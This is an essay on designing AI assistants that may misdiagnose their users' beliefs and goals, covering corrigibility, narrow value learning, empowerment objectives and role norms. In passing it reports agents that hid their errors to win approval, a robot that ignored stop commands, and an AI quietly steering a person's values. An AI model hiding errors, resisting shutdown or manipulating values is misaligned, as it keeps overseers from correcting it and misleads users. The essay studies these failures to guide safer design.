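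With the combined model as its partner, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the partner's building moves from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3 per cent. Real participants also needed significantly fewer moves with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

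This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from corrections in a large world, but we can learn little about diagnosis from it. The participants could see the blueprint and were trying to follow it, so nobody broke a block because of a false belief about what the house needed, and a broken block nearly always meant that the block was wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge the result against that task, not by whether the user was pleased. In a coding version, the assistant would have to pass tests that the user can't see, which would give it a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. This could help the developer who asks for the wrong repair, but the researchers haven't tried it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in the same interview that he saw assistance games mainly as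 a tool for analysis, and that current methods couldn't track uncertainty well enough to make very advanced systems safe.

### Learning only what the task needs

On Arbital, Christiano defends narrow value learning, in which a machine learns only a person's goals in a particular task. He argues that this could guide even a machine that plans far better than people do, because some narrow goals are very general. For example, people want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand their own wishes better. An assistant that pursued these goals well could be very capable without working out what its user ultimately values. It could also help people think by removing mistakes they would recognise, while leaving the conclusions to them.

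*What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want within some domain. The simplest method is to imitate the person, which requires no diagnosis. But an assistant that imitated our flight user would avoid early flights as long as the user didn't know about the train. If the user instead judges the assistant's behaviour, the assistant can become better than the user at the task, but the judgements it learns from may rest on false beliefs.

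So narrow learning removes less of the problem than it first seems to. The flight assistant doesn't have to decide whether a good life includes more sleep, but it still has to distinguish a taste for sleep from ignorance of the train, a misread confirmation and a change of plan, since the user would recognise each of these if the assistant pointed it out. It also has to decide whether to act on the user's impulse to cancel at night or on their regret in the morning.

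### Leaving the user in control

A corrigible assistant could leave that decision to the user, but Armstrong argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that this doesn't require much less knowledge of people. He imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer asks for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photographs go on top.

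Armstrong also describes harder versions of the case, in which a fair selection is less clearly the right answer. In one, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery. In another, the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, which he misremembers. The valet then has to choose between the man as he is, the man as he was, and the man as he thinks he was. In a third, the billionaire decides to give to charity instead, but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so almost anything the valet tells him will shape his values.

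A designer could forbid lies and threats. Armstrong argues that this won't help if an AI can convince anybody of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. The AI would instead have to compare what the person ends up believing and valuing with what they ought to believe and value, which would require most of the work of learning human values. He accepts that weaker forms of corrigibility can be useful along the way.

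Christiano answered that an AI should be judged by what it is trying to do. He doesn't want an AI to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation, and he can ask it what it is trying to achieve. If it admits that it wants him to believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. An AI that passed many such tests would either be corrigible or be keeping up an elaborate set of lies, and he thinks that difference is clear enough to base a definition on.

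Armstrong wasn't satisfied, because a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping his employer write the will. Another commenter described an AI that is completely honest but overrates certain kinds of moral argument. It might lead someone to a wrong conclusion without either of them noticing. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wants an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and he doesn't expect it to remove the possibility of moral error.

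Armstrong's argument is strongest where people's values are vague and the assistant has great influence over them, as with the charity. Christiano's test works well for a flight. If the assistant mentions the train and the user asks why, it can answer that it thinks the user may not know about the train and could save 50 euros by taking it. The user can check the timetable and say whether they want such messages in future. This requires only the few easy predictions about people that Christiano's earlier argument relied on.

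### Helping without working out the goal

An assistant might avoid inferring preferences altogether. *AvE* (2020) proposed that it should instead increase the person's ability to affect their surroundings, which researchers call empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) developed a version that works in larger environments. Its objective is

Σ γ^t × I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

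Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the person's action, s⁺ is a situation at some later time, and γ makes later steps count for less. The mutual information I measures how much the action reveals about what happens later. Suppose a person presses each of two buttons half the time. The mutual information is one bit if the buttons lead to different rooms and zero if they lead to the same room. An assistant that unlocked a second room would therefore raise its score without knowing which room the person preferred.

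The method measures how much influence people actually have, given how they behave, rather than the most they could have. *AvE* had estimated influence by simulating random actions and measuring how much the final situation varied, which is hard to do in large environments. In experiments, the newer method outperformed earlier ones in a grid world full of obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together.

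The paper also proves that more influence guarantees the person a certain average reward over a long enough period. The proof assumes that the person can reach every situation, that their possible goals are spread evenly over these situations, and that they choose by the Boltzmann rule. The guarantee that the assistant helps therefore depends on a human model, even though the assistant can work without one.

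A flight assistant of this kind might hold a seat on both flights, which would suit both a user who wanted to sleep and one who had just learned about the train. It still couldn't choose between them if the user left the decision to it. The measure also counts influence the user doesn't want. An accidental tap that cancels a whole trip has a large effect on the future, and the formula doesn't distinguish it from a deliberate choice.

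An assistant that increases its user's influence can also reduce a bystander's, according to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), for example by controlling access to something both need. An assistant that held the last seats on two flights would leave its user with more options and another traveller with none. To avoid this, a designer would have to include bystanders in the assistant's objective and decide how much their options count.

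### Hedging when beliefs are unknown

Jessica Taylor suggests another way to act without knowing what the user believes. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, she imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and nobody knows which. Each solar panel absorbs only one of the colours, and the assistant has to buy panels for the user without being able to find out which colour the user expects.

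Taylor's rule is to buy in the same proportions as everybody else. Suppose people buy 1,000 panels in total, 600 for green light and 400 for blue, and the user can afford ten. The assistant buys six green and four blue, so the user has 1 per cent of the working panels whichever colour the sun turns. Ten green panels would give them about 1.7 per cent under a green sun and nothing under a blue one. A user with a firm opinion about the colour could expect to do better by favouring it, but the rule keeps a user without one from falling behind.

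The assistant doesn't need a model of this user's beliefs, but it does need to know what the user's competitors believe, or at least what they buy. The rule suits things, such as money, that the user can divide and wants mainly to keep pace with others. An early flight can't be divided, but a ticket that the user can change later serves a similar purpose, because it works reasonably well whichever explanation of the cancellation is right.

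### Following the norms of a role

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that individual preferences are the wrong target. People build their preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding, and those preferences change over time and conflict between situations. A reward function may still be adequate for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

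Such a standard could make some diagnoses unnecessary. Suppose people agree that a good travel agent tells clients about cheaper ways to make the same trip and confirms any expensive change. An assistant that followed this standard would mention the train to everyone who cancelled an early flight, as the template message described earlier does. It would also have to report a stop it expected the user to overlook, even if the user would never complain, so the standard would limit how it could use its knowledge of the user's weaknesses.

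Other norms still require some diagnosis. A good travel agent doesn't take advantage of a client's confusion, so the agent has to be able to recognise confusion to some extent. Nor is an agent doing the job well if they explain the timetable every week to a client who simply likes sleeping in. Tan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument, and people will disagree about what a good assistant should do. But designers can publish a norm for people to debate, which is harder to do with an inference about one user's mind.

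### Rules for a flight assistant

The evidence supports several rules for designing an assistant that will sometimes misdiagnose its user:

1. **Keep several causes open, including "something else".** Milli's robots did better with too many features than with too few, and the robot arm that learned less from corrections it couldn't explain avoided false conclusions. After the cancellation, the flight assistant should keep all five explanations on its list, and leave some probability for a cause it hasn't thought of.
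2. **Count approval as evidence only about what the user could see.** The builder went wrong by ignoring this, as did the CUDA agents that learned to hide their errors. If the user accepts a late flight without having heard of the train, the assistant has learned little about how they value sleep.
3. **Base the human model on how people actually behave.** In Minecraft, the efficient planner predicted real players poorly, and in the simulations of biased people, a rough model of the right bias usually beat the assumption of random error. For flights, even a short list of common travel misunderstandings would help.
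4. **Keep the stop control outside the learned model.** Carey's faulty robot ignored orders because it used the faulty formula to decide whether to obey. A cancel button should work whatever the assistant has concluded about the user's reasons for pressing it.
5. **Store a preference with its reason and its limits.** The assistant that learned from edits already kept its preferences in words and applied them narrowly. A flight assistant could also record a possible reason, as in "avoids early flights, possibly because of airport transport".
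6. **Choose repairs that are cheap to undo and easy to notice.** This rule rests on arithmetic more than on experiments.

Suppose that on the next trip the assistant thinks it equally likely that the user values sleep at 90 euros, or values it at 10 and doesn't know about the train. The early flight costs 90 euros and the late one 140, so the wrong choice leaves the user 40 euros worse off in either case, and the average loss is 20 euros whichever flight the assistant books. An exchangeable early ticket costs 8 euros more, and exchanging it takes effort worth 2 euros. If the assistant books this ticket and mentions the train, a user who wants to sleep will switch, and the average loss falls to 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 euros. The exchangeable ticket is better than the ordinary early one if the probability that the user wants to sleep is above about 0.21.

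Buying an exchangeable late ticket at the same extra price without mentioning the train would be much worse. A user who didn't know about the train would see no reason to exchange the ticket, so the average loss would be 8 + 0.5 × 40 = 28.
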